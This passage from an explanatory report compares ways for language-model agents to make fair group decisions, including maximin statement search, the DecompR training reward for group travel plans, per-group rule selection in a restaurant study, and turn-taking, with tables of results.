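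The guarantee covers only the statements that the program considers. To make the calculation feasible, Blair and Larson propose adding tokens in blocks, which leaves out many possible statements. They prove that the resulting loss of Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the missing statements may include one that everybody would have liked. The same risk applies when an agent shortlists itineraries for a program to choose from.

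The tests of the maximin search used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The first two columns of numbers in the next table show the statement's highest perplexity under any one person's model, so lower is better. The first column covers three issues, with Llama 3.1 writing and scoring the statements. The second and last columns come from the appendix to Blair and Larson's 2025 version of the paper, where Gemma 2 wrote statements on five issues. The last column shows the average worst rank when GPT-4.1 ranked six methods from each person's point of view.

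| | Llama writes and scores | Gemma writes, Llama scores | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | **2.9** | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Search that looks a few tokens ahead | 4.2 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Best of 4 or 5 ordinary drafts | 6.4 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Best of 50 ordinary drafts | – | **7.6** | **3.3** |
| Habermas Machine's method, by prompting | 9.7 | 12.5 | 5.4 |

Both searches did best when the same model guided the search and scored the result. When a different model did the scoring, even the best of five ordinary drafts beat them. Part of their advantage therefore seems to come from fitting one model's predictions of what people would say. Those predictions are also fairly inaccurate. Blair and Larson compared the model's probabilities with 42 people's real ratings of statements and found a positive but "still somewhat low" correlation, which rose when the model had more of the person's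 written opinion.

One run used 41 people's opinions about improving an American county, and beam search again had the lowest perplexity (3.3, against 6.2 for the best of four drafts). The winning statement calls for better housing, transport, mental-health services and roads, and for a welcoming community. Few people would object to it, but it gives none of these goals priority. A maximin search may lead to such vague wording in large groups, where most specific proposals displease somebody.

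### Training with a different reward

Developers can change what an agent's training rewards instead of controlling its output. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual practice of having a language model give each group plan a single score. The model has to estimate how well the plan serves each person and decide how much each person counts, and it may not do this consistently. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for two to eight people and reworded each in 55 ways without changing its content. In one case, discussing the travellers in a different order raised a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. For medium and good plans, the variance of the scores was almost twice as large with eight people as with two.

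The proposed solution, DecompR, estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately and combines the estimates using weights fixed before any plan is evaluated. Travellers with more restrictive or conflicting requirements get more weight. In one example, travellers A, B and C have weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and their satisfaction scores for a plan are 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. The simple average is 0.72, but the weighted score is only 0.55 because A has the most weight and the lowest satisfaction.

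Zheng and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model with four different rewards and tested it on the 650 trips of the travel benchmark.

| Reward used in training | Average utility | Fairness, all trips | Fairness, easy trips | Fairness, hard trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 6.17 | 48.1% | **60.5%** | 37.7% |
| Judge's overall score | 6.50 | 46.4% | 58.5% | 35.8% |
| Judge's scores on several criteria | 6.31 | 46.6% | 59.8% | 35.9% |
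| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2% | 58.1% | 36.5% |
| DecompR | **7.07** | **49.8%** | 60.1% | **39.8%** |

The three ordinary rewards raised average utility but lowered fairness, so training on pooled scores can increase total benefit while making shares less equal. DecompR raised both average utility and fairness, but the gain in fairness was small. Hard trips, which mostly have larger groups, still scored 20 points lower than easy ones after training, compared with 23 points lower before.

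It is also unclear which part of DecompR helped. In the rewording test, changes in the judge's weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in scores. DecompR also uses software tools to check facts and requirements for each traveller, and these checks may matter more than the weights. A reward that combined the checks with equal weights would have separated the two effects, but none of the four rewards did this.

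DecompR's reward is a weighted sum that favours the traveller who seemed hardest to please at the start, even if another ends up worse off. With the weights in the example, a gain of 0.1 for A outweighs a loss of 0.7 for the more easygoing B. A Nash reward would adjust as the plan changed, because the weight it gives to a small gain is inversely proportional to the person's current satisfaction. At the satisfaction levels in the example, A's gains would count about 2.4 times as much as B's, but B's would count more if B fell below A. A maximin reward would count only the gains of whoever was worst off.

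These rewards also respond differently to group size. Suppose one traveller has A's difficulty score and everyone else has B's. With the setting Zheng and colleagues used in training, that traveller's weight would be 69% in a pair and 31% in a group of six. Equal weights would fall from 50% to 17%. Maximin gives the worst-off person all the weight at any group size, but the lowest of several uncertain estimates is often low by mistake, especially in larger groups. Part of a plan's reward in training would then come from avoiding the judge's errors.

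The idea of modelling each person separately is a few years older. Fish and colleagues describe 2022 work in which Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a model to write consensus statements, using predictions of each person's preferences and a formula for the group's welfare. Other alternatives to a pooled reward wouldn't necessarily help a minority. Forster and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal to train models on "maximal lotteries", a voting rule that respects majority preferences. Five of the six friends prefer the concert and the football match to every other pair, so this rule would select that pair with certainty.

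### Choosing a rule for each group

If people's sense of what is fair depends on the group, a system could use different rules for different groups. Waterschoot and colleagues tested this in their restaurant study. They took 890 earlier human judgements of group recommendations, had a large language model add written reasons for the scores, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the result. For each new group of five, the system used each of six rules to pick a restaurant. The fine-tuned model predicted how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find each pick, and the system recommended the one with the best average.

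Each participant judged recommendations from only one method, on a scale from −3 to 3. These are the average ratings:

| | Fair to all members | Members will be satisfied | Members will agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen by the model | **0.82** | 0.68 | **0.81** |
| Members choose in turn | 0.61 | **0.70** | 0.74 |
| Utilitarian | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Maximin | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
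| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most Pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's choices did well, but their lead of 0.21 in fairness over turn-taking could easily have arisen by chance, since only about 40 people rated each method. The model's advantage was clearest in groups with two opposing camps, where participants rated its choices significantly fairer than those of the utilitarian rule or approval voting.

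In the four groups where one person disagreed with the rest, the model chose the utilitarian rule twice and turn-taking twice, but never maximin. Its training data came from outsiders, so the method optimises for how fair a recommendation looks to them, which can differ from how well it serves the worst-off member. Because every group had five members, the study can't show whether adapting the rule helps more as groups grow.

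A language model could instead mediate without a fixed rule. Forster and colleagues report a 2026 comparison by A. P. Uchoa and colleagues, in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while a formal aggregation rule tended to raise overall utility. The stakeholders were fictional students, parents and others in education. Forster and colleagues point out that the comparison included only one aggregation rule. It therefore doesn't show that mediation would protect people better than maximin or the Nash rule. Such a mediator can also favour groups that express themselves fluently. "Fair Agents", the voting system that Forster and colleagues propose instead, is still untested.

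### Taking turns

When a group makes many decisions, its members can take turns choosing. Participants in the restaurant study rated turn-taking well, but they judged only one restaurant at a time, in a story where the group had already visited three others.

To see what taking turns can achieve, suppose six people go out once a week for six weeks. Five always prefer A, one always prefers B, and each person gets 1 point whenever the group does what they prefer.

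| | Each A-lover gets | The B-lover gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides every week | 6 | 0 | **30** |
| Each person chooses once | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| A and B alternate | 3 | 3 | 18 |

Taking turns lowers the total by 13% and guarantees the B-lover one good week out of six. In a pair with opposite tastes, turns don't lower the total, and each person gets three good weeks out of six. Everyone chooses equally often in both groups, but the min–max ratio falls from 100% in the pair to 20% in the group of six, so equal influence doesn't guarantee equal benefit.

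On a short trip, such as one with four evenings for six travellers, some people may never get a turn. An agent could instead record what each person has received so far and use that in the next decision. For the six friends who wanted two outings, the Nash rule would choose the concert first. If it then maximised the product of everyone's points from both outings, it would choose the boat trip over the football match, because Finn has only 1 point from the concert and would get none from the football. This gives Finn a total of 4 points instead of 1 without the friends planning both outings in advance, but the agent still needs to know that Finn didn't enjoy the concert.
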